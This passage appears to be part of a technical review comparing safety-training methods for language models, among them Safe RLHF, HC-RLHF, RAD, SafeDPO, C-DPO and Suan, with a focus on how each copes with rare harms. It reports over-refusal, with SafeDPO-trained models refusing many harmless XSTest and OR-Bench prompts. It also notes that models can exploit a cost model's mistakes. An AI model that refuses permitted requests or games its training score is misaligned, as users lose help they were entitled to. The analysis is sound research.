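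These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the experiments differed in several ways. Dai and colleagues used a classifier's raw score with a moving multiplier, and GPT-4 chose between pairs of responses. Pandit and colleagues used a probability, a chat model with earlier safety training and a hand-built set of examples. People labelled each response safe or unsafe. Nobody has yet run the comparison that would settle the matter, which is to train with and without the ranking terms while keeping the starting model, data and constraint the same.

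For rare harms, the more important change is probably the starting model. A harm that made up 1% of the 2,500 training pairs would have only 25 examples, so most of the classifier's ability to recognize it must come from Llama's pretraining and earlier safety training. That may well be a better source than a small set of new labels, but nobody checked what the classifier had learned from it about each kind of harm. The errors that matter most here are harmful responses judged safe. Of the 786 Safe RLHF model responses that the classifier passed, human experts judged 72 unsafe, about 9%. The old cost model passed only 94 responses, but its error rate among them was similar, with 8 judged unsafe.

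### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues also drop the moving Lagrange multiplier. They subtract a penalty of fixed weight, which applies only while the average cost is above its limit:

$$\max_\theta \; J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\theta),\, 0\}$$

As before, $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Suppose no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. Then, by Theorem 4.1 in the paper, the best solution to this problem earns at least as much reward as the best solution that obeys the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$.

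The proof starts from a solution that stays within the limit. This solution incurs no penalty, so the best penalised solution must have at least as much reward. If the best penalised solution exceeded the limit by more than $\varepsilon$, its reward minus its penalty would be less than $R_{\max} - \lambda\varepsilon$, which is at most zero, so the solution within the limit would score higher. This last step assumes that the solution within the limit has a reward of at least zero. The theorem allows rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, so the weight needs to be $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. That is easy to fix, but the theorem also covers only the exact optimum, which reinforcement learning may never reach. In practice the group chose $\lambda = 20$ by experiment. At 30, every response fell in the region that the classifier scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

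The paper states that its "certifiable" guarantee covers only the average, not each response as the word suggests. The penalty switches off when the average is within the limit, which may make matters worse for rare harms. The paper's settings list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, which under Safe RLHF's sign convention mean limits of 0.4 and 0.5 on the average probability of harm. Suppose a batch has four responses, three with a harm probability of 0.05 and one with 0.99. The average is 0.285, so the penalty is off and nothing in that update discourages the harmful response. A Lagrange multiplier would have kept some weight on that response's cost.

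The same penalty works differently when applied to single responses, because safe responses can't offset an unsafe one. In another experiment, the language model wrote ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, and the system chose the candidate with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for that candidate's cost. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the Safe RLHF model wrote the candidates.

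### How much each change contributed

Pandit and colleagues trained all four combinations of cost model and constraint and tested them on JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts in ten categories of harm. Human judges and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, rated the responses.

| Cost model | Constraint | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
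| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Moving multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

This is the paper's best evidence, since neither judge is the cost model used in training. The new classifier alone added 14 percentage points and the fixed penalty alone 10.5, but together they added 34.5. One possible reason is that a cost between 0 and 1 gives a weak signal unless its weight is large, and a multiplier tuned for Safe RLHF's wider range of costs may have stayed too small.

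Other comparisons are less favourable to the new model. On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred its responses to Safe RLHF's for harmlessness by 677 wins to 455, with 40 ties. It beat SACPO, a stepwise method built on DPO, by 554 to 509 with 109 ties, and the new classifier classified 919 of its responses as safe, compared with 922 of SACPO's. Its advantage over SACPO was mainly in helpfulness. Each JailbreakBench category has only 20 prompts, so a result such as two failures in 20 on privacy is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 32%. Some of the classifier's own examples also follow JailbreakBench's design, which makes the benchmark a weaker test on unfamiliar harms.

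### A confidence bound on the average cost

The average cost that Safe RLHF measures comes from a sample of responses, and the true average could be higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this uncertainty with a method they call HC-RLHF. It has two stages, each with its own set of prompts. The first trains the language model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

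$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau, \qquad K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C]$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C]$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled costs, $\tau$ is the limit, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of returning an unsafe model. $B$ is the batch size, $n_s$ is the number of prompts held back for testing, and $t$ is the usual multiplier from Student's $t$-distribution. The factors 4 and 2, which came from experiment, make the constraint stricter than a single test would need, because training repeatedly checks the model against the same data, which can make the model look safer than it is.

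The second stage tests the finished model on the held-back prompts. It computes an upper bound on the true average cost,

$$U = \bar{C} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\; t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

from the mean $\bar{C}$ and standard deviation $s$ of $m$ responses. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can fall back on the earlier model. An unsafe model can pass only if the bound falls below the true average, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This assumes that the sample mean is roughly normal, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts which were rare in training could become common after release.

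A model can still satisfy the bound when a small share of its responses are very harmful. In the earlier example, 99% of responses had a cost of −2 and 1% a cost of +50, for a mean of −1.48. The standard deviation is about 5.2, so with 4,000 test responses and $\delta = 0.1$ the margin is only about 0.1. The bound is therefore about −1.38, and the model passes a limit of zero. The pessimistic training constraint does detect the problem. With batches of 64, $K(\delta)$ is about 0.69 and the left-hand side is about +2.1, well over the limit. But the standard deviation also rises when some responses are unusually *harmless*, so penalizing it is an imprecise way to discourage rare harms.

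To test the guarantee, the group trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times with 1,000 prompts, a limit of zero and $\delta = 0.1$. None of the 30 models had an average cost above the limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 30 would meet the limit about 4% of the time. Every model also passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting one that exceeded the limit. In another experiment, the group used both methods to train Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits. The HC-RLHF models met all five, while the Safe RLHF models missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

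All of these results measure safety with the cost model used in training. A more independent comparison used GPT-4 to judge responses to 100 unseen prompts. On harmlessness, HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF 46 times, lost 29 times and tied 25 times. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in fifteen. HC-RLHF's advantage on helpfulness was clearer, with 55 wins and 30 losses.

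### A constraint on the whole distribution

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) goes further. It constrains the distribution of costs relative to that of the reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, begin from first-order stochastic dominance. In this setting, it means that if one sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any point in the ordering. Few pairs of distributions satisfy this exactly, so RAD adds up the gaps at which the trained model is better and requires the total to reach a target $\kappa$:

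$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\big)_+ \, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost below which a share $q$ of responses fall, so $Q(0.9)$ marks the start of the worst tenth. The subscript $+$ replaces negative gaps with zero. The weight $w(q)$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts, and a constant weight counts all parts equally. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) puts weight $1/(1-\alpha)$ on the worst $1-\alpha$ of costs and none on the rest. A power weight, $(1+a)q^a$, rises smoothly towards the tail.

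To train under this constraint, RAD samples responses, sorts their costs into quantiles and compares them with the reference model's. It makes the comparison using optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and adds a smoothing term to make the result differentiable. A response receives a bonus for each quantile that its cost falls at or below, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of these bonuses.

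With a constant weight, RAD's constraint is no stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose the reference model gives ten responses with a cost of 0 each, and the trained model gives nine with −12 and one with +30. The positive gaps add up to $9 \times 12/10 = 10.8$, which meets a target of 10 even though the worst response is far worse. The average cost is −7.8, which would fail a limit of −10. In general, the positive gaps total at least as much as the improvement in the average, so any model that lowers the average by $\kappa$ also satisfies the unweighted constraint. If only the worst tenth is weighted, the trained model fails, because the only gap that counts is negative and contributes nothing.

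The experiments fit this analysis. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with BeaverTails preferences, using a RAD target of 10 and a Safe RLHF limit of −10. The same cost model used in training scored 93% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe, compared with 92% for unweighted RAD and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. The CVaR version had a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, which is the tradeoff one would want from it. By the reward model's scores, it was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the power and exponential versions were about as helpful.

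A more independent test used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that were not part of training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The table gives the results against Safe RLHF, averaged over three training runs.

| RAD weighting | Wins | Ties | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Near one chosen quantile | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
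| Worst costs only (CVaR) | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang distortion | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Exponential | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Power | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

The evidence is strongest for the power and exponential weights, which have leads of 9.7 and 8.1 percentage points. For the power version, wins varied by only 2.0 points between runs and losses by 2.7. The CVaR lead of 3.7 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Weighting the tail therefore seems to help somewhat on unfamiliar prompts, but these are overall rates, and a method could improve them without reducing the rarest harms.

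### When the score itself is wrong

HC-RLHF and RAD train their cost models on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's label terms. Without those terms, zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, and when Dai and colleagues tried such a model, the sign of its score predicted the safety labels poorly. A certificate that the average cost is below zero is therefore weak evidence that people would call the responses safe. RAD partly avoids this problem by measuring costs against a reference model, so a constant added to every score cancels out. But comparisons also allow all the scores for a single prompt to shift together, which can move even harmless responses to that prompt into the high-cost tail.

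Restoring the label terms would fix the zero but not the scores for harms that were rare in the cost model's training data. Suppose a language model gives 4,000 test responses, 40 of them harmful in a way the cost model fails to detect, and each of those 40 gets a cost of −1. The other costs average −2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. HC-RLHF's upper bound is then about −1.96, and the language model passes easily. More test responses would narrow the margin, but the average would still be wrong. Tail weighting would miss the harmful responses too. If the costs follow a bell curve, the worst tenth starts at about −0.1, so a weight on that tenth leaves out all 40. Training would instead focus on the responses with higher costs, which may include harmless answers whose costs are too high.

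HC-RLHF's test would give better evidence of safety if people labelled the held-out responses. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are harmful, they would need to check 230 and find none harmful. To test for a rare harm, all the prompts would have to concern that harm, since a random sample would contain almost no relevant prompts.

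## Does training directly on safety-labelled preferences avoid the problem?

SafeDPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO) to safety without a reward model or a cost model. Because it has no learned harm score and no limit on that score's average, a language model cannot exploit the score's mistakes, and very safe responses cannot offset very harmful ones. Both problems contribute to the scarce-data weakness. SafeDPO still relies on human safety labels, however, and discards some of them.

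### From a ban to a reordered dataset

Dai and colleagues first aimed for a ban on harmful responses, then settled for a limit on the average cost. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the original aim. They give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the true helpfulness and harmfulness of a response, which nobody observes directly. With the new reward, DPO's exact formula for the best language model becomes

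$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every unsafe response gets a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous request with harmful instructions 60% of the time, a safe alternative 30% of the time and a bare refusal 10% of the time. The helpfulness rewards for these responses are 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Under the ordinary reward, the best model gives the harmful instructions 83% of the time. Under the new reward, it never gives them and instead gives the safe alternative 89% of the time and the refusal 11% of the time. The helpfulness reward still affects how often the model gives each of the remaining responses.

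There must be something left to choose from. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least some positive number $\delta$. They call this assumption mild because a refusal is always available as a safe response, and their proof supports them. It replaces the infinite penalty with a finite one, $C$, and finds that the total probability of unsafe responses is at most $\varepsilon$ once

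$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

If rewards span a range of 10, $\beta$ is 0.1 and safe responses start with a probability of 1%, a penalty of about 11.2 keeps unsafe responses below one in a thousand. If safe responses start at one in a million, the penalty only has to rise to about 12.1. The rarity of safe responses therefore hardly matters in theory, but it matters much more in practice because training can only use the safe responses that somebody has sampled.

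Nobody can compute the formula itself, since that would require the reward and cost of every possible response. But DPO needs only ordered pairs, and a reward of minus infinity settles the order of any pair with one safe and one unsafe response. SafeDPO takes pairs that people have ranked for helpfulness, along with a safety label for each response, and treats them as follows:

- If the preferred response is safe, it keeps the pair as it is.
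- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them.
- If both responses are unsafe, it drops the pair.

In Safe RLHF's serial-killer example, SafeDPO ranks the refusal above the more helpful planning advice. It then trains on the resulting dataset with the usual DPO loss.

Kim and colleagues prove that this loss equals the one they would get from preferences generated by the new reward. The proof is straightforward except for pairs with two unsafe responses, where the Bradley–Terry model requires subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined. Kim and colleagues exclude these pairs because the best model would never give either response. But it would never give the unsafe response in a mixed pair either, so excluding pairs with two unsafe responses is a design choice. This is better than ordering the two responses by helpfulness, which would teach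 the model to prefer the more useful of two harmful answers, but they could also have been ordered by harmlessness.

SafeDPO needs no harmlessness rankings, and it trains with two networks in memory, compared with six for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO in about 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, including the time to train its reward and cost models.

### The safety margin

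Reordering alone treats a safe response that beats a harmful one just like a safe response that beats a slightly less helpful one. SafeDPO therefore adds a margin $\Delta$ to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(g - (h_l - h_w)\Delta\big)\big], \qquad g = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

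The label $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. After the reordering, $h_l - h_w$ is 1 for mixed pairs and 0 for pairs with two safe responses, so the margin affects only the mixed pairs. The scaled gap $g$ measures how far training has moved the language model towards the winner and away from the loser.

For a mixed pair, the strength of the next update is proportional to the weight $\sigma(\Delta - g)$, where $\Delta$ is the margin and $g$ is the gap. Without a margin, a pair whose gap has reached 2 has a weight of $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, and training mostly moves on to other pairs. With a margin of 10, the weight is $\sigma(8) = 0.9997$, so updates on that pair are almost as strong as they were at the start. The weight falls to a half only when the gap reaches 10. Since $\beta$ is 0.1, this requires the winner's probability relative to the loser's to grow by a factor of $e^{100}$.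 A response's probability is a product over all its tokens (words or parts of words), so over 200 tokens this is a factor of about 1.6 per token.

Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the best solution, because unsafe responses have zero probability in that solution, which makes the gap between safe and unsafe responses infinite whatever the margin. In practice, training stops long before reaching that solution, so the margin does affect the resulting model. A margin of 50 made the models less helpful, and the researchers recommend values between 0 and 10.

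*BSO* derives the same margin from a finite penalty. If each unsafe response loses $C$ points of reward, the probabilities of any two responses under the best model satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{p(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} e^{-C(h_w - h_l)/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the chance that people find one response more helpful than the other. Fitting this ratio by logistic regression gives SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta = C$. The margin is thus the price, in units of helpfulness, of being unsafe.

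This derivation applies to pairs in their original order. Suppose people find a harmful response more helpful than a safe one in 73% of comparisons, which is a lead of 1 point, and the penalty is 10. The loss is then lowest when the safe response leads by 9. After the swap, the safe response wins every comparison, so the loss keeps falling as its lead grows and never reaches a minimum. *BSO* also swaps and drops pairs in its experiments, because large penalties made training unstable. Its theorem shows where the margin comes from but doesn't apply to the loss that either method uses in practice.

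The paper's own method, BSO, differs from SafeDPO in how much it emphasises mixed pairs. In SafeDPO a pair's weight can't exceed 1, but in the preferred version of BSO it keeps growing as the gap falls further below the margin. On models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, this version was both safer and more helpful than SafeDPO. However, the results were sensitive to the size of the penalty. On the smaller model, a penalty of 30 worked best, and safety got worse at 40 and above. The formula alone would give a mixed pair at the start of training about $10^{15}$ times the weight of a pair with two safe responses, so the experiments' cap on the size of each update must have greatly limited the effect of this weighting.

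### Relatives that keep more of Safe RLHF

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) removes the reinforcement learning but keeps the reward model, the cost model and the limit on the average cost. Its method, C-DPO, is a primal–dual form of DPO, which means it alternates between improving the language model and adjusting the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. For a given $\lambda$, it scores every response in the dataset as $r - \lambda c$, draws new preferences from those scores and trains the language model on them with DPO. It then adjusts $\lambda$ according to the average cost of the new model's responses, as Safe RLHF does.

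Suppose a harmful response has reward 2 and cost 3, and a safer one has reward 1 and cost −2. At $\lambda = 0.4$ their combined scores are 0.8 and 1.8, so the safer response wins 73% of the new preferences. At $\lambda = 1$ the scores are −1 and 3, and the safer response wins 98%. If the cost model had mistakenly given the harmful response a cost of −2, the harmful response would win 73% of the time at any value of $\lambda$. C-DPO therefore passes the cost model's errors on rare harms into the preference data.

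C-DPO also limits only the average cost, so individual responses can still exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues used it to train Llama-2-7B and sampled five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the average cost was −0.58, which meets their limit of zero, and the average reward was 4.26, compared with 0.39 for the Safe RLHF model Beaver-v1. But the costs varied so widely (±16.70) that, if they follow a bell curve, nearly half of the responses had costs above zero. Beaver-v1's average cost was −11.64, so much of C-DPO's advantage in reward came from allowing an average cost closer to the limit. The two models also had different starting points.

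The one-shot method of Huang and colleagues calculates the multiplier once, before training, but it still needs either reward and cost models or extra language models in their place. Kim and colleagues trained both versions at several settings. At its safest setting, the version with extra language models gave 90.6% harmless responses but was barely more helpful than the starting model. The version with reward and cost models never exceeded 50% harmless responses.

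SACPO, the stepwise method that Pandit and colleagues used for comparison, trains for helpfulness first and safety second. The formula for the best model under $r - \lambda c$ shows why the two stages can be separate:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r - \lambda c}{\beta}\right) = \Big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\Big] \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda c}{\beta}\right)$$

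The part in square brackets is, up to rescaling, the best model for helpfulness alone. A second round of DPO can use that model as its reference and train on harmlessness preferences. This approach needs no cost model, but it adds a training stage and requires choosing that stage's strength well. Like SafeDPO, it learns about harm from human judgements.

### Results on familiar harms

Kim and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a release of the Peking group's data with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. All of their own models started from a version of Alpaca-7B that they fine-tuned on the same dataset. The table shows how a reward model and a cost model released by the Safe RLHF group scored responses to the test prompts. The helpfulness scale runs from 0 for the starting model to 10 for DPO trained on helpfulness alone.

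| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 45.5% | 0.0 |
| DPO, helpfulness preferences | 37.6% | 10.0 |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe winner | 49.8% | 9.1 |
| DPO, harmlessness preferences | 75.7% | 0.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 4.2 |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 2.8 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 4.6 |

The third row comes close to isolating the effect of the swap, because that version deletes every pair in which people preferred an unsafe response, whereas SafeDPO deletes only those with no safe alternative and swaps the rest. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues gave both methods a margin of 10. The version without swapped pairs reached 62.1% and SafeDPO 97.2%, so the swapped pairs account for the whole difference of 35 percentage points. Removing the pairs that reward harmful answers evidently isn't enough, because the model also needs pairs in which the harmful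 answer is rejected.

Adding the margin improved DPO on harmlessness preferences much more, from 76.8% to 93.9%. This version keeps pairs with two unsafe responses and ranks the less harmful one higher, but it still did slightly worse than SafeDPO, which drops those pairs. Dropping them therefore probably does little damage on average. But the two methods also rank pairs of safe responses differently, and an average over all the prompts doesn't rule out damage on a few kinds of harm.

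Human judgements give a more modest picture than the table. Five annotators judged two responses from each model to 100 test questions. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 93.2% of Safe RLHF's and 43% of the starting model's. On helpfulness, SafeDPO scored 49.9% and Safe RLHF 49.7%. With only 200 responses per model, a difference of about one percentage point in safety could easily be chance. The two methods look equally good, which still favours SafeDPO given how much less computation it needs. (Kim and colleagues also ran Safe RLHF with a smaller batch size than its developers used, to fit it in memory, and this may have held it back a little.)

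The starting model scored highest for helpfulness in these human ratings, at 86.8%. The group had told annotators to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, and to count a safe redirection as unhelpful. Many of the questions ask for something harmful, so SafeDPO's score near 50% doesn't mean it is unhelpful half the time in ordinary use.

### Over-refusal

The clearest cost of SafeDPO appeared on XSTest, where GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

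| Training | Harmless responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, harmlessness preferences | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Safe RLHF gave harmful responses to 31 of the 200 harmful prompts and wholly or partly refused 8 of the 250 harmless ones. SafeDPO gave no harmful responses and refused 31 harmless prompts. Which result is better depends on how often a system's users ask harmful questions. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful and all the harmless ones were as tricky as XSTest's, SafeDPO would prevent about 16 harmful responses in every 10,000 prompts and refuse about 910 more harmless prompts than Safe RLHF. Most harmless prompts are less tricky than XSTest's, so there would be fewer extra refusals in practice.

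The extra refusals are mistakes in generalisation, though Kim and colleagues attribute them to banning unsafe responses outright. The ban gives the ideal model in their derivation no reason to refuse a harmless question, since an answer is safe and keeps its full reward. But the training prompts mostly invite harm, and in thousands of swapped pairs a refusal or a redirection is preferred to a direct answer. The language model can easily learn from this to refuse prompts that contain alarming words.

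Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found the same problem on a wider range of models. They taught eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained each on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with several methods. These included DPO, SafeDPO, their own method, Suan, and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains towards a fixed gap between two responses. The table averages their results over the eight models. OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that look harmful. On the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, a language model rated the helpfulness of responses from 1 to 5.

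| Training | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Refusals (XSTest) | Refusals (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

Models trained with SafeDPO refused about a fifth of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. For example, when a user asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, the SafeDPO version of Mistral-12B replied that this wasn't possible. The loss of quality on ordinary requests is more worrying. Gemma-2's helpfulness fell from 4.37 to 2.13, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 64% to 33%, where guessing would give 25%. A low rate of harmful answers means little when a model is this degraded, because garbled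 answers are also harmless.

The training set-up may have caused much of this damage. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small add-on layers on compressed copies of the models, with a learning rate 200 times the rate Kim and colleagues used. Such layers usually need a higher rate, but a margin of 10 keeps the updates large for longer, and the combination may have changed the models too much. Cherednichenko and Klypa also chose Suan's settings based on its results on AlpacaEval, XSTest and one of the harmful-prompt benchmarks, but used the published settings for the other methods. The comparison is good evidence that SafeDPO can fail badly outside its original set-up, but weaker evidence that Suan is the better method.

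### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Cherednichenko and Klypa connect the loss of quality to a property of DPO called likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, training can reach a gap of 2 by raising the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 and lowering the other's by 10. It can reach the same gap by lowering the first by 5 and the second by 25. In the second case, the preferred response becomes about 150 times less likely than before, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which nobody has labelled.

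When they trained Gemma-2, the probability of the preferred responses fell markedly under both DPO and SafeDPO. Suan largely prevented this. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

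The first part of the loss has a margin with the opposite sign to SafeDPO's, so each pair's influence on training fades sooner. The second part is smallest when both responses are as likely as they were under the reference model, and it grows as either probability rises or falls from that point. The loss therefore directly penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability, even if the other response's probability falls further.

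With the paper's settings ($\tau = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$), the pull towards the reference model can never exceed 0.05 per response. The push from the first part drops to that level when the preferred response is about seven times as likely as the other, and from then on the push and pull can balance. SafeDPO's push has only fallen by half when that ratio reaches $e^{100}$. This difference would explain both why Suan's models stay useful and why they gave harmful answers to HarmBench prompts more than twice as often as SafeDPO's.

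SafeDPO's guarantee of zero probability covers every unsafe response, but its training data contains at most one per pair. Lowering the probability of one set of harmful instructions also makes similar instructions less likely if the network treats them alike. If it doesn't, some of the probability removed may go to a harmful response with different wording. Safe RLHF might sample and score that response, but SafeDPO never samples from the model it is training.

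### What happens to rare harms

Like a cost model, SafeDPO learns about a rare harm from pretraining and a small number of human labels. *BSO* acknowledges that noisy, incomplete or biased labels lead to the same errors in the trained model. Two features of SafeDPO can make a shortage of labels worse.

First, SafeDPO drops every pair in which both responses are harmful, so it loses the most data on the kinds of request that the model most often answers harmfully. Suppose the model that wrote the training responses answers one rare kind of request harmfully 90% of the time. Of 100 pairs, about 81 will have two harmful responses, 18 will be mixed and one will have two safe responses. SafeDPO drops the 81 and learns to avoid the harm from only the 18 mixed pairs, whereas Safe RLHF's cost model would learn from all 200 labels. If the model answered harmfully half the time, SafeDPO would drop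 only 25 pairs and keep 50 mixed ones. A prompt with no safe response in the dataset drops out of training altogether.

Developers could fix much of this with little extra work. If 10% of responses are safe, sampling 20 per prompt gives an 88% chance of getting at least one safe response. Developers could also write a refusal and pair it with each harmful response, though training on more refusals would probably increase over-refusal.

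Missed harms are a more serious problem. If annotators mistake a tenth of the harmful responses to these requests for safe ones, and make no other errors, about 15 of the 81 pairs with two harmful responses will look like mixed pairs. SafeDPO will then train the language model to prefer the mislabelled response in each. Only about 16 real mixed pairs will keep their correct labels, so nearly half of the pairs that look mixed will have a harmful winner. If the mistakes are random, they partly cancel out, because similar responses win in some pairs and lose in others. But if annotators consistently miss one form of the harm, such as a polite answer that excuses an abuser, SafeDPO will keep training the model to prefer it. A cost model would also learn to miss that form, but random errors would affect it less, since nine out of ten labels on harmful responses would still be right.

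The other feature is the margin, which gives common harms a larger share of the training weight for longer. For example, the mixed pairs might have the same proportions as the BeaverTails entries, with 48 on violence for every one on child abuse, and the model might have reached a gap of 2 on violence but made no progress on child abuse. Without a margin, each violence pair would have a weight of 0.12 and each child-abuse pair 0.5, so child abuse would get 8% of the total weight. With a margin of 10, all the weights would be close to 1 and its share would be 2%. Ordinary DPO shifts weight towards whatever the model hasn't learned yet, and a large margin delays that shift.

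It is also harder to find out what a SafeDPO model has failed to learn about harm. Developers can test a cost model on a few hundred labelled examples of a rare harm and see how often its score has the wrong sign. SafeDPO has no separate harm score. The language model's probabilities reflect both harm and helpfulness, with no zero point to separate safe responses from harmful ones, so developers have to sample responses and have someone label them.

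The optimality proof gives no assurance about prompts unlike any in the dataset. It applies to a model that minimises the loss over all prompts and responses, while training minimises it over 27,000 pairs. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how the network generalises. The perfect score on XSTest's harmful prompts, which weren't in the training data, suggests that refusal generalises widely, and this could protect against a rare harm whose prompts sound dangerous. It would do little for the child in BeaverTails who asks about a teacher's abuse, because a refusal would fail the child too. To give a good answer, the model has to know what makes a bad one harmful.

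## Can written rules replace harm labels?

Developers can write rules for what makes a response harmful and have a language model, the grader, check each response against them. This takes far fewer human labels than training a cost model, and developers can write a rule for a harm before anyone has collected an example of it. But the grader still has to recognise the harm, so a gap in the grader's training may simply replace the shortage of labels.

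Two methods from 2022 came close to replacing harm labels with written rules. DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue system, had a second reward model that took a rule as input and estimated whether a response broke it. That model learned from people's judgements of more than 14,000 conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional AI instead had a language model compare responses under general principles, such as choosing the less harmful one, and then trained an ordinary reward model on the comparisons. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that principles this broad leave the language model to decide what is harmful. Their method, developed at OpenAI, uses much narrower rules and feeds a language model grader's answers directly into the training reward.

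### From a policy to a reward

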